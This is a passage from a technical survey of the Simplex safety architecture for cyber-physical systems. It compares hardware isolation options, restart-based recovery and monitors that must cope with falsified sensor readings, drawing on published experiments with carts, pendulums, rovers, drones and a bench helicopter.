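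Devices such as network cards and camera interfaces can also interfere, because they can often write directly to memory without involving a core. These writes delay the cores' own memory requests and can overwrite the monitor's data, since the memory protection inside a core doesn't apply to them. Many chips have a separate unit, the IOMMU, that limits which memory each device can reach, but the designer has to configure it.

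Two techniques reduce the timing problem. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for each group of programs, so the primary can't push out the monitor's data. Memory bandwidth reservation gives each core a budget of memory accesses per period and pauses any core that uses it up early. If the memory can always serve 10,000 accesses per millisecond and the primary's cores may use 6,000 in total, 4,000 remain for the monitor. The calculation has to use the rate the memory can sustain under the worst access pattern, which can be far below the peak rate on the data sheet.

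Neither technique helps if the whole chip fails. A dip in voltage, a clock fault or overheating can affect every core at once. Many chips also contain privileged firmware that controls power and resets, and a bug in that firmware can stop the monitor's core even if the designer has divided the memory carefully.

### Using a second board or chip

The clearest way to separate the monitor and backup from the primary is to run them on their own small board, wired to the sensors and actuators. The primary runs on a larger board and sends its commands over a link. A crash, overloaded memory or a broken processor on the primary's board can then affect the monitor and backup only through that link or through something the boards share, such as the battery.

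A second board adds weight, wiring and power consumption, and the link between the boards can be slow. In *FLYOS*, Farrukh and West measured the round-trip time for a command and its acknowledgement between the two boards of a commercial Intel drone. Over 2,000 messages, the average was 10 ms and the maximum was 302 ms. On their own system, which ran both sides on one board, the average was about 0.0005 ms and the maximum was 0.009 ms.

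These figures overstate the delay that a second board adds. The Intel drone's flight controller handled messages only in the time left over from its control loop, and the messages also passed through extra routing software. A direct link with a dedicated real-time task should be faster. In a Simplex system, a slow link need not endanger the plant, because the monitor and backup are on the same side of the link as the sensors and actuators. If a command from the primary arrives 302 ms late, the switch rejects it and uses the backup's command, so the delay reduces availability but not safety.

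An FPGA in a separate chip gives much of the same protection with less weight, although the two chips usually share a board and a power supply. The FPGA can also check the timing of the primary's software for signs of an intruder. Some products, such as AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, combine an FPGA and several processor cores in one chip. This saves space, but the processor side can write the FPGA's configuration. Faulty or hostile software that gains access to the configuration port can erase the monitor while the machine is running. The designer should lock the port after start-up or choose a separate FPGA that loads its configuration from its own memory.

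### Loading the backup only when it is needed

An idle backup in an FPGA takes up space that other circuits could use. Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues avoid this in *Leveraging the Partial Reconfiguration Capability of FPGAs for Processor-Based Fail-Operational Systems* with a design called Dynamic Simplex. It relies on partial reconfiguration, which changes one region of the FPGA while the rest keeps working.

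In the prototype, the primary runs on two cores in lockstep. Both cores execute the same instructions, and a circuit compares the results. If the results differ, a management processor disconnects the primary from the devices it controls, then copies a small processor and the backup's program into the FPGA and starts them. In normal operation, that part of the FPGA can hold other circuits, such as an accelerator for work that doesn't affect safety.

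Here is how the optimised version compares with an equivalent design that keeps the backup loaded all the time:

| | Backup always loaded | Backup loaded on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Time from fault to start of the backup's program | 0.005 ms | 0.82 ms |
| Logic cells in use during normal operation | 2,932 | 1,209 |
| Registers in use during normal operation | 3,171 | 1,459 |

Copying the configuration takes nearly all of the 0.82 ms. Before optimisation, this step took between 1.4 and 3.5 ms, depending on where in the FPGA the backup was placed. Neither controller runs during the copying. The cart covers only 8 mm in 0.82 ms at 10 m/s, so the gap would hardly matter. For a machine with a 4 ms control cycle, the gap lasts a fifth of a cycle, and the backup still has to compute its first command afterwards.

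The prototype's larger limitation is that it switches only on lockstep errors. Lockstep detects a random hardware error in one core, but it misses a software bug that gives the same wrong result on both. If the cart's neural network commanded acceleration towards the wall, both cores would produce the same output and the prototype wouldn't switch. Dörr and colleagues limited the experiment to lockstep errors to study the handover, and they allow for other detectors. A complete Simplex system would need a monitor that tests the plant's state, and that monitor would always have to stay loaded.

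Loading on demand also means that the backup is only a file in main memory until the primary fails, so damage to the file can go unnoticed. The system should check the file regularly, and engineers should practise loading it. The safety argument must also cover the path from main memory to the FPGA, since a fault there would leave the machine with no backup.

### Dividing one chip with a hypervisor

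A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating systems and divides a computer into separate domains. Each domain runs its own operating system, so the monitor can keep running in one domain if Linux crashes in another. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor called CLARE to build two Simplex systems with neural networks as their primary controllers. CLARE assigns cores, memory and devices to each domain, partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth.

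The first system balanced a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Linux and the neural network ran on three cores, while the monitor and backup ran in a safe domain with its own core and a small real-time operating system. Linux couldn't reach the motor or the position sensors directly, so the safe domain read the sensors, sent the state to Linux and collected the network's command. Every 2 ms, the monitor calculated x'Px and checked that Linux was still delivering fresh commands. After a switch, the backup kept control until x'Px had fallen to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. In one test, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the neural network was in control, and the monitor switched to the backup, which recovered it.

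In 10,000 samples, the trip through Linux and back, including the network's computation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The control period was 4 ms, so the slowest trip had 0.02 ms to spare, and a longer test might well have produced a late command. A late command would reduce availability but shouldn't endanger the pendulum, because the monitor switches to the backup when a command is missing. Calculating x'Px took less than 0.4 µs.

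The pendulum's switching rule is weaker than its isolation. The monitor tests only the current state, but the Simplex proof requires testing the states the plant could reach before the backup takes effect. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they didn't predict those states because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never arose in their experiments. But for a linear model with four variables, predicting one step ahead takes about as many multiplications as the test itself, so omitting it saves very little time.

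Judging by the published task schedule, the missing margin may have to cover a reaction delay of about 8 ms. If the plant leaves the trigger set just after the sensors are read, the next reading comes 4 ms later, the monitor may see it 2 ms after that, and the control task may apply the decision another 2 ms later. Nesti and colleagues simulated recoveries from the edge of the ellipsoid with the model's parameters varied by 5 per cent, and every sampled state was recoverable. This suggests there is some room outside the ellipsoid, but the simulations do not show whether it is enough for 8 ms of the worst possible command.

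### A rover with two copies of Linux

The second CLARE system drove a small rover along a corridor. The safe domain controlled the motors and read a LiDAR, while the other domain had the camera, the internet connection and the neural network. The two domains exchanged data through two shared-memory buffers, and each domain could write to only one. More than 99 per cent of round trips through these buffers took 10 µs or less, which is negligible in a 100 ms control period.

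The monitor limited the rover's speed according to its distance from obstacles, instead of testing for a recoverable state. It allowed at most 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the next, and it stopped the rover in the innermost zone. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one period. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, and the monitor limited its speed in several places.

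This attack tested the speed limits but not the hypervisor, because nobody tried to break out of the Linux domain or overload the memory from inside it. The attack also removed the neural network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, which the researchers had used to partly justify making the side zones small. They had also wanted to avoid unnecessary stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. Because the 1 m/s limit is part of the unverified primary, the side zones should instead be large enough for the fastest speed the motors can produce, which was about 3 m/s.

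Both of the rover's domains ran Ubuntu 22.04 and the ROS 2 robotics middleware. A bug triggered by a particular input or date could therefore stop both, even if the hypervisor works perfectly. The pendulum's small real-time system doesn't share this weakness with Linux. The rover's safe domain also depended on a single LiDAR. In the journal version, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate detector for sensor faults, but they did not build one.

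The hypervisor made a second computer unnecessary but took a lot of engineering. The rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores, and the team had to divide the network and USB ports between the domains. It took them several attempts to get the allocation right and to make ROS 2 communicate quickly and reliably between the domains.

### Failover on a drone

FlyOS, the single-board system that Farrukh and West compared with the Intel drone, also divides its processor between Linux and the real-time operating system Quest. Quest has three of the four cores, the motion sensor and the motors, while Linux has the fourth core and the camera. The hypervisor divides the shared cache and occupies less than 4 KB in each domain. After start-up, each domain manages its own devices, so the hypervisor adds little delay to normal control. VirtualDrone uses a similar division to defend a drone against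 attackers.

FlyOS reverses the usual Simplex arrangement by running its normal flight controller on Quest and the backup on Linux. The motor task sends regular heartbeat signals to show that it is still working, and the hypervisor checks for them every 2 ms. If they stop, Quest shuts down the normal controller, starts two small tasks to operate the motors and sensor, and alerts the backup in Linux.

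Farrukh and West tested this by making the motor task send old commands, which also stopped its heartbeats. These were the worst times they measured:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Detecting the missing heartbeat | 2 ms |
| From detection to the first valid hover command at the motors | 0.77 ms |
| Getting a simple hover command from the backup in Linux | 0.41 ms |
| Starting the emergency landing mode in Linux | 84 ms |

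The stages partly overlap, so the times don't add up to a total. In the flight test, the drone needed 2.51 s after detection to return to a stable hover, about 900 times as long as it took to detect the fault and send the first valid command. The drone was mounted in a frame that let it turn but not fall, so the test couldn't measure how much height it would have lost.

The failover also depends on Quest, because the backup's commands reach the motors through Quest's tasks. If Quest crashed, the flight controller in Linux would still work, but its commands could not reach the motors. Farrukh and West left the failure of a whole domain to future work. Like the timed challenges in the wheel-motor prototype, heartbeats do not detect a controller that sends wrong commands on time, so a Simplex system would still need to check the drone's state.

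### What each option protects and costs

A hypervisor can reduce certification work if it isolates the domains from each other. Farrukh and West argue in *FlyOS* that engineers could certify each domain separately, at the level its own tasks require. Changing the camera software would then not require reviewing the flight controller again. But the hypervisor has to meet the highest of those levels, because every domain depends on it. Engineers also have to show how much one domain can slow another, and Farrukh and West were still investigating some of these effects.

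Using two boards simplifies the isolation argument, because the reviewer mainly has to examine the link, the power supply and the shared sensors. The extra weight hardly matters for the cart, so a small second board is probably the best choice there. A drone weighing a few hundred grams may have no room for one. An FPGA suits a control law that is short and unlikely to change, but every change needs specialist engineers and another round of verification.

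| Option | Faults it can contain | What the two sides may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boards | Crashes, overloads and hardware faults on the primary's board | Battery, sensors, actuators | Weight, wiring and power consumption |
| FPGA in a separate chip | Crashes, overloads and hardware faults in the primary's processor | Board, power supply, clock, sensors, actuators | An extra chip and FPGA expertise |
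| FPGA in the same chip as the processor | Operating-system crashes and overloaded cores | Power supply, clock, management firmware, configuration port, sensors, actuators | FPGA expertise and a review of the firmware |
| Backup loaded into the FPGA on demand | Faults that a permanently loaded detector recognises | All of the above, plus main memory | About 1 ms of extra delay and proof that loading works |
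| Hypervisor | Operating-system crashes, and memory overloads if the budgets hold | The whole chip, its firmware and the hypervisor, plus sensors and actuators | Cores taken from the primary and certification of the hypervisor |

A designer can combine these options. A hypervisor can keep a faulty Linux system away from a backup that flies the drone home, while a small separate board only lands the drone if the main chip fails. If the budget allows only one ordinary board, restarting it quickly is another way to recover from a software crash.

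Isolating the hardware doesn't help when the plant itself changes. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, warns that physical damage can alter the plant's dynamics so much that the original backup no longer works. It proposes a version of Simplex based on robust control, which is designed to tolerate differences between the plant and its model.

The table below lists the minimum isolation needed to contain each kind of fault. It assumes that the backup's side reads the sensors directly and has the only path to the actuators.

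| Fault | Least isolation that contains it |
|---|---|
| The primary computes an unsafe command | None beyond the monitor and switch, so one operating system is enough |
| The primary hangs or uses too much processor time | A real-time operating system that guarantees time for the monitor and backup |
| The primary writes to the monitor's memory | Memory protection between programs, provided the kernel works |
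| The primary's operating system crashes | A hypervisor that gives each side its own cores and devices |
| The primary overloads the cache or main memory | A hypervisor with cache partitioning and tested memory budgets |
| The hypervisor or the chip's privileged firmware fails | A separate chip that can start and run without the first |
| The whole processor chip fails or overheats | A separate chip with its own clock |
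| The board loses power | A second board with its own power supply |
| A sensor gives false readings | No computer isolation is enough; the monitor needs a different kind of sensor |
| An actuator wears out or the plant is damaged | No computer isolation is enough; the machine needs a spare actuator or a backup designed for the damage |
| Both controllers rely on the same wrong specification | No computer isolation is enough; engineers have to check the specification against real operating conditions |

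## Recovering a single computer by restarting it

A reboot replaces everything in a computer's memory with a fresh copy of the software from read-only storage. This removes a frozen operating system or an intruder's code without anyone diagnosing the fault. Nothing updates the actuators while the computer is down, but many machines have enough inertia to change little in that time. If the machine is far enough from its limits when the reboot begins, the backup controller can still recover it afterwards. One ordinary board can then recover from an operating-system crash that would otherwise require a hypervisor or a second computer.

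### Restarting when the backup or monitor misses its slot

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) uses a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that restarts the processor unless the software resets it in time. In each 50 ms cycle, the primary computes a command, and the monitor stores its verdict in memory with the cycle number. Just before the cycle ends, the backup computes its own command from a new sensor reading. A small verified program then compares the stored cycle number with the current one. If they match, the program sends the chosen command to the actuators and resets the watchdog. If the monitor or backup has crashed or is running late, the program does not reset the watchdog, and the computer restarts at the end of the cycle. The computer also restarts if the operating system freezes, because nothing can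 then reset the watchdog.

The backup-first design of Abdi and colleagues restarts the computer only when a backup misses its slot. A hung monitor doesn't require a restart, because a safe command is already in the buffer. The design also allows one processor to run several pairs of controllers. Each backup stores the time it last finished in memory that survives a reboot, and after a restart the computer reruns only the backups that had not finished. A backup that finishes but crashes before storing the time will run twice, so its command must be harmless to repeat, as "apply full braking" is and "add another 10 ml" is not.

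The measured restart time must include everything up to the backup controller's first command, not just the time until the operating system is up. Jagtap and colleagues measured it externally, using a pin that the backup switched on as soon as it had run. The manufacturer's boot procedure for their board took seconds. They cut the restart to under 250 ms, or five control cycles, by packing the control software into the bootloader and not initializing hardware that the software didn't need.

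### Three conditions for surviving a restart

The design assumes that each actuator holds its last command while the computer restarts. The general condition for a safe delay then has to cover both a cycle that ends normally and one that ends in a restart. A command is acceptable only if, with the actuators holding it,

1. the plant is in the recoverable set after one cycle,
2. the plant is in the recoverable set after one cycle plus a restart, and
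3. the plant stays in the safe set throughout.

"Recoverable" is stricter here than in an ordinary Simplex system, because the backup itself must have a command that meets all three conditions from every recoverable state. A command can meet either of the first two conditions without meeting the other. For example, a strong upward push lasting 50 ms may be right for a sinking drone, but the same push could send the drone far too high if the motors hold that command for 300 ms.

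The monitor applies the same test to the primary's command. Since that command takes effect only at the end of the cycle, the monitor first uses the last reading and the last command to predict the state at that moment. After a restart it has no record of the last command, so it always chooses the backup in the first cycle.

Suppose the cart's computer takes 1 s to restart, and it crashes while the cart is moving at 10 m/s and the primary is commanding full acceleration. The cart travels 11.5 m during the restart and reaches 13 m/s, then needs another 16.9 m to stop. The required distance is therefore 28.4 m instead of 10 m, or 29.4 m including the 50 ms cycle in which the crash happens. With a 250 ms restart, this total would be 15.0 m. The monitor tests the command that the primary actually proposes, so even with the 1 s restart it can let the cart coast at 10 m/s until the wall is 20.5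 m away.

If the computer crashes during full braking, the cart needs no extra distance, because the actuators are already holding the right command. A reset line that applies the brakes directly would make this true of every restart, and it costs much less than keeping 18 m of floor empty.

For many plants, no single command keeps the plant safe throughout a restart from every starting state. The recoverable set shrinks as the restart time grows. For a linear plant, Jagtap and colleagues calculate this set by starting with the safe states and repeatedly discarding those with no suitable command. If no states remain, the designer has to loosen the safety limits or find a board that boots faster.

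### Tests with injected faults

Jagtap and colleagues tested the design on a simulated inverted pendulum and on a real bench helicopter, which has two fans on an arm that can rise, tilt and turn. The aim with the helicopter was to keep the fans from hitting the surface below. Calculating its recoverable set took four hours on a laptop.

They injected seven kinds of fault. When the primary produced no output, sent the maximum voltage or controlled the plant worse and worse, the backup took over without a restart. The other four faults caused a restart: a task that used too much processor time, a task that held on to the serial port, a frozen operating system and a reboot. The plant stayed safe each time. An ordinary Simplex system on a single board would not tolerate those four faults.

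The pendulum was an easy case because its equations describe a weight on a pole almost 10 m long, which falls slowly. Without control, a slight lean grows by only about 5 per cent in the 300 ms that one cycle and a restart take, but on a half-metre pole it would double in that time.

The helicopter is better evidence because it was a real machine, but its motors got their voltages from a separate PC, which kept running while the board restarted. If a board is wired directly to the motors, its output pins can send invalid signals during a reboot. Jagtap and colleagues suggest putting a small chip between the board and the motors to hold the last valid command.

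### Scheduled restarts against an attacker

A watchdog doesn't stop an intruder who keeps every task on time while sending harmful commands. The system in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore restarts the computer on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. A separate microcontroller, which serves as the root of trust, counts down and then triggers the main processor's reset pin. After each boot it accepts one restart time and ignores all further requests, so an intruder can't postpone the restart.

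Each boot begins with a secure execution interval, in which the network, the serial port and the debugging interface stay closed. The design assumes that an attacker needs one of these to get in, so the freshly loaded software is trustworthy while they are closed. During the interval, the backup controls the plant while another task looks for the longest time that can safely pass before the next restart.

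That task assumes that an attacker takes over as soon as the interfaces open, can send any command within the actuators' range, and leaves the worst one in force during the reboot. For a restart time to be safe, no such attack can break a safety limit before the reboot finishes. The backup must also be able to bring the plant into the recoverable set from every state the attacker could have reached by then, without breaking a limit. The task tries a longer time after each success and a shorter one after each failure. When its computing slot ends, it subtracts the time it has used and sets the timer. The interfaces then open and the primary starts.

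When the cart is moving at 10 m/s, an attacker can do the most harm by accelerating it fully. If T is the time from opening the interfaces to the end of the next reboot, the cart must be at least 10 + 16T + 2.4T² metres from the wall. At 60 m, T can be up to 2.3 s, so with a 1 s reboot the timer can run for at most 1.3 s.

At 28 m no safe time exists, because the reboot alone would take too long. The computer then extends the secure interval, keeping the interfaces closed while the backup controller brakes the cart. Two seconds later the cart has stopped 18 m from the wall, and the timer can be set to 1.7 s.

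### How much time the restarts take

Abdi and colleagues calculated safe restart times for the same type of bench helicopter and for a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s, measured | 10 s, assumed |
| Calculated availability | 64.3% | 99.9% |

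The helicopter's primary would lose more than a third of its time to reboots and secure intervals, while the warehouse's would lose almost none. With a 10 s reboot every 6,235 s, the warehouse's primary would be running at most 99.8 per cent of the time, slightly less than the published figure. Both averages also depend on guesses about how often each plant would be in each part of its range.

Abdi and colleagues then emulated four attacks, each starting after the intruder had broken in, and both plants stayed within their limits. On the real helicopter, they stopped the primary, falsified sensor readings inside the software, and switched off the fans immediately after each secure interval. In the simulated warehouse, they turned on both heaters with the outside temperature at 45 °C.

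When the fans shut off after every interval, the helicopter stayed safe but made no progress, because it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering. An attacker who can break in again after each boot can therefore still stop the machine from doing its job. Abdi and colleagues call shutting off the fans the worst-case attack, but the fans can also push downwards, which should bring the helicopter down faster. The calculation of safe restart times covers downward thrust, but the experiment did not test it.

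### Choosing the schedule and checking the software

A designer can also calculate the restart schedule in advance, so the system doesn't have to do reachability calculations in every secure interval. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli do this for a plant held near one operating point in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018), whose title uses an older term for refreshing software before it fails. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) extends the method to a plant that moves between operating points. The extended method authenticates each new target because it may arrive over a compromised link. A schedule fixed in advance has to suit the worst state it covers, whereas a run-time calculation can allow more time between restarts when the plant is far from its limits.

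If the guaranteed schedule is too fast to be practical, restarting less often may still reduce the risk, but it can also increase it. Suppose an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage within 20 minutes of each boot. Restarting every 20 minutes gives the intruder 72 chances a day, or about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is lower than the risk without restarts if most attacks need hours to succeed, but if an attack can only work in the first few minutes after a boot, the restarts have raised the daily risk from 1 per cent to 51. Abdi and colleagues plot an example in which restarts increase the risk for a long period for this reason.

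A reboot also doesn't remove the vulnerability that let the intruder in. The prototype therefore changes the order and timing of its tasks after each boot, which makes an attack harder to repeat. *YOLO*, a design by Arroyo and colleagues, resets the computer every few seconds and varies its software each time.

Restarting is useless if the attacker has altered the stored software. Read-only storage prevents this, but then every update requires physical access to the machine. In *Secure Reboots for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Banerjee, Hounsinou and colleagues (2022) instead use secure boot, which checks a digital signature on each piece of software before running it. They report overhead as low as 0.08 per cent. Their backup controller runs in a separate partition and controls the plant during the reboot, so a slow boot mainly reduces availability.

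They also show that a badly chosen restart schedule can repeatedly cut off the same task. If a task runs every 50 ms and the computer restarts every 1.02 s, some runs have only 10 ms before the reboot interrupts them. Making the restart period a multiple of 50 ms avoids this.

### Comparing restarts with a second controller

System-Level Simplex keeps its backup on dedicated hardware, so its recoverable set doesn't depend on how long the primary's computer takes to boot. Jagtap and colleagues say it tolerates all seven of the faults they consider, as their own design does, but it needs an extra board or chip.

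*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) covers restarts, Simplex and dual redundancy in one model. In dual redundancy, two identical controllers take turns, and each restarts while the other controls the plant. The model divides time into states such as normal, corrupted, restarting and under backup control, and calculates how long the plant can spend in each.

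In its simplest form, the method is to find a safety margin c that the plant must have when an attack begins. An attacker in control for a time η must not be able to use up more than c, and the trusted controller must be able to restore the margin within a further time τ. The plant then survives repeated attacks if they begin at least η + τ apart.

Al Maruf and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that had to stay at least 2 units from the car in front. Distances are in the model's own units.

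| Design | Attacker in control | Restart, repair or handover | Trusted control needed afterwards | Largest loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *YOLO* | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None | 0.115 |
| Dual redundancy | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None | 0.115 |
| Scheduled restart with a secure interval | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.132 |
| Restart triggered by a crash | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.090 |
| BFT++, which delays the backup's input | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.109 |

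These results don't rank the designs fairly, because the restart lasts 0.5 s in *YOLO* and 0.1 s in the other two restart designs. Dual redundancy has the same times as *YOLO* here, and justifies its second controller only if switching is much faster than restarting. The framework also assumes that the actuators receive a zero command during a restart. The cart would then coast, and with a 1 s restart it would need 20 m, compared with 28.4 m if the actuators held full acceleration.

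Al Maruf and colleagues tested Simplex only against random failures, where the car lost 13% of its distance, and classed it as unsuitable for systems under attack. They object to redundancy because an attacker can exploit a weakness that all the controllers share. This is a serious problem for two identical controllers on the same network, but much less so for a different, simpler backup on its own chip with no network connection. The comparison therefore doesn't show that restarting is safer than dedicated hardware.

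### Faults that a restart does not clear

Jagtap and colleagues assume that the hardware is reliable, because restarting can't repair a broken processor. They also assume that the backup and monitor are fail-silent, meaning that each either works correctly or stops producing output. If a stray memory write changes the monitor's threshold, the monitor still produces results on time, so the watchdog never expires. Memory protection makes this less likely, and a scheduled restart would at least limit how long the damage lasts.

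The design also needs the operating system to run without failing after each boot for as long as the restart took. Abdi and colleagues' backup-first design similarly needs the gap between faults to be longer than the least common multiple of the backups' periods, which is 200 ms for backups that run every 40 and 50 ms. Random glitches are usually far enough apart, but a software error triggered by a particular input may recur too soon, because the same input can crash the computer again as soon as it has booted. For this reason, restarting Ariane 5's inertial units would not have helped. A counter that survives reboots can detect such a loop, and the computer can then load a minimal program that only brings the machine to rest.

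The security version excludes attacks that jam the sensors or feed them false signals from outside. The software is clean when the secure interval starts, but a false position reading would still lead to the wrong restart time.

### Plants that are too fast for a reboot

Restarts suit slow, stable plants such as heating systems, but not machines with fast or unstable behaviour or narrow safety margins. For an unstable plant, the security version can tolerate an attacker's control only for a limited time. Suppose small deviations grow in proportion to e^(λt) when nobody controls the plant, and the actuators are equally strong in both directions. Let r be the largest deviation from which the actuators can still bring the plant back. An attacker who starts with the plant exactly on target can push it to a deviation of r(e^(λT) − 1) in time T. This stays below r only if T is less than ln 2/λ,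 the time in which an uncontrolled deviation doubles.

The reboot and the primary's working time together have to fit within that doubling time. For a weight balanced on a 1 m pole, the doubling time is about 0.22 s, so the helicopter board's 0.39 s reboot is too long. The pole would have to be more than 3.1 m long to leave the primary any working time. Estimation error and tighter safety limits shorten the available time further.

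A faster boot can make restarting workable for more plants. Jagtap and colleagues were working on a version that first starts the backup on one core and then loads the larger operating system on the others. The estimator has to be ready just as quickly, which rules out slow-starting autopilots like the one on Lemieux-Mack and colleagues' rover.

Another option is to keep the secure interval but drop the reboot. In *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) run the safety calculation in TrustZone, a protected area that some ARM processors provide. This let the bench helicopter manoeuvre in a region 234 per cent larger than with restarts. The primary also keeps its memory, including any login to a ground station. Processors with TrustZone generally cost more, and ordinary reboots worked just as well for the warehouse.

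Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Chameleon*, consider reboots too slow for real-time, safety-critical machines, so they replace only the compromised part of the software with a neural network trained to imitate it. Under attack, their robotic vehicles finished an average of 7.8 m from their destinations, within the 10 m that counted as success. Unlike scheduled restarts, the method needs a separate detector to notice the attack and assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights. The network also has no safety proof, so in a Simplex system it could keep the primary working but could not replace the backup.

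## Protecting the monitor against falsified measurements

A restart gives the monitor clean software, but it still makes wrong decisions if someone has falsified the measurements it reads. The margins for sensor noise don't protect against this. Engineers can measure how often a noisy sensor is wrong and by how much, and different sensors rarely make the same error at once. But an attacker can give several sensors the same error and time it to do the most damage, and testing can't show how often that will happen. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) therefore allows false readings of any size and pattern, and assumes a limit only on how many sensors the attacker controls.

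Signing the messages doesn't solve the problem either. A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that sound can alter the readings of a drone's motion sensor. The sensor would then sign the wrong value.

An attacker can also disturb the plant itself, and uncompromised sensors will then report the disturbance correctly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) simulated a mobile network in which hostile phones created real extra traffic. The monitor switched to the backup when it should have. The network stayed within its limits with two extra sessions per control period but not with five, because the backup couldn't shed that much load. Engineers can measure how much load the backup can shed and design for it. Falsified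 readings are harder to deal with because the monitor may not detect the danger.

### How many sensors it takes

Suppose the cart has three range sensors and an attacker can falsify at most one of them. If they read 20 m, 20 m and 14 m, at least one of the two matching readings is genuine, so the wall is 20 m away. If the sensors are noisy, the monitor can use the middle reading, which never falls outside the range of the two genuine readings, whatever the false reading is.

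With only two sensors, reading 20 m and 14 m, the monitor can detect that one is false but can't identify which. The same readings would appear if the wall were 20 m away and the second sensor false, or 14 m away and the first sensor false, so better software can't separate the two cases.

If up to q sensors may give false readings, recovering the quantity they measure takes 2q + 1 sensors. Detecting a false reading takes only q + 1, because at least one sensor is then correct and any false value will differ from its reading. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) finds the same difference for the state of a whole plant, where detection needs enough redundancy to lose q sensors and recovery needs enough to lose 2q.

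### When the sensors measure different things

Now suppose the cart has two range sensors and a speed sensor. If the range sensors read 20 m and 14 m, the monitor still can't tell which reading is false, even with three sensors. The speed sensor doesn't help because it measures only how fast the cart is moving, and both range readings fall at that rate.

A state is observable if engineers can calculate it from a series of readings, the known commands and a model of the plant. The cart's distance and speed are observable from one range sensor, because the change in distance gives the speed. A speed sensor alone can't determine the distance. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can recover the state when any q sensors are corrupt if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed, a property called 2q-sparse observability. The cart with two range sensors fails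 this test for q = 1, because removing both range sensors leaves only the speed sensor.

To determine the state when up to q sensors may be corrupt, the monitor needs the state to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2q sensors. If q of those sensors give readings that fit one state and the other q give readings that fit the other, either group could be corrupt, so the monitor can't determine which state is correct. This can't happen if the state is observable without those 2q sensors, because the remaining readings would differ between the two states.

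For a linear plant, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the readings are y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e is nonzero only for corrupt sensors. With n state variables, the state is observable if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. The direct test recalculates the rank for every possible way of deleting 2q rows of C. This takes 70 calculations with 8 sensors and q = 2, but about 850 million with 40 sensors and q = 5.

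q must be less than half the number of sensors, however good they are. As *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out, several states can fit the same readings once half the sensors are corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues showed that q can reach this maximum for almost all randomly chosen matrices A and C. On real machines it often can't, because engineers use each sensor for a single purpose, as on the cart.

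### A theorem for Simplex monitors

Al-Eryani's theorem applies this condition to the Simplex switch. A monitor that leaves the primary in charge for as long as the plant is in the trigger set can guarantee safety against q corrupt channels (streams of readings) if and only if the state is 2q-sparse observable.

The theorem assumes an exact linear model, noiseless measurements and no reaction delay. It also assumes that the attacker corrupts the same q channels throughout, and it allows the attacker to influence the primary. If the attacker could switch sensors while the estimator was collecting readings, the designer would have to count every sensor corrupted during that time.

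When the condition holds, the monitor can calculate the true state, and the ordinary Simplex proof applies. When the condition does not hold, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce identical readings, by the argument for 2q above. This is the δ = 0 case of Wan and colleagues' lower bound, so the monitor must either interrupt the primary unnecessarily in the safe state or fail to intervene in the unsafe one. This limit applies to every monitor that reads those channels, including one with unlimited computing power or a neural network trained on any number of past attacks.

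This half of the proof also assumes that the primary can drive the plant into the unsafe state that the sensors can't identify. In Al-Eryani's six-cell network, the primary couldn't reach that state with only one or two actuators, so the impossibility argument didn't apply. Where the primary can reach it, the argument holds at any noise level, because adding the same noise to identical readings doesn't make them different. The other half of the proof requires noiseless sensors, since noise leaves some uncertainty even when no measurement is falsified.

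The monitor often needs less than the full state. If the only danger is the wall ahead, the cart's sideways position doesn't matter. Let H be the matrix that picks out the quantities in the safety limit, so that the plant is safe while every entry of Hx is within bounds. Confusing two states does no harm if they have the same Hx. The weaker condition therefore requires Hz = 0 for every difference z between states that becomes undetectable when some set of 2q channels is removed.

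Tan, Ong and colleagues had already used an equivalent condition in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) to prove that a barrier-function filter can keep a plant safe. Al-Eryani adds that a Simplex monitor requires this condition. Neither result guarantees that an existing backup will work, because a feedback law that uses other state variables can still compute its command from false values. The designer therefore also has to check which measurements the backup reads.

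### Five monitors facing the same attack

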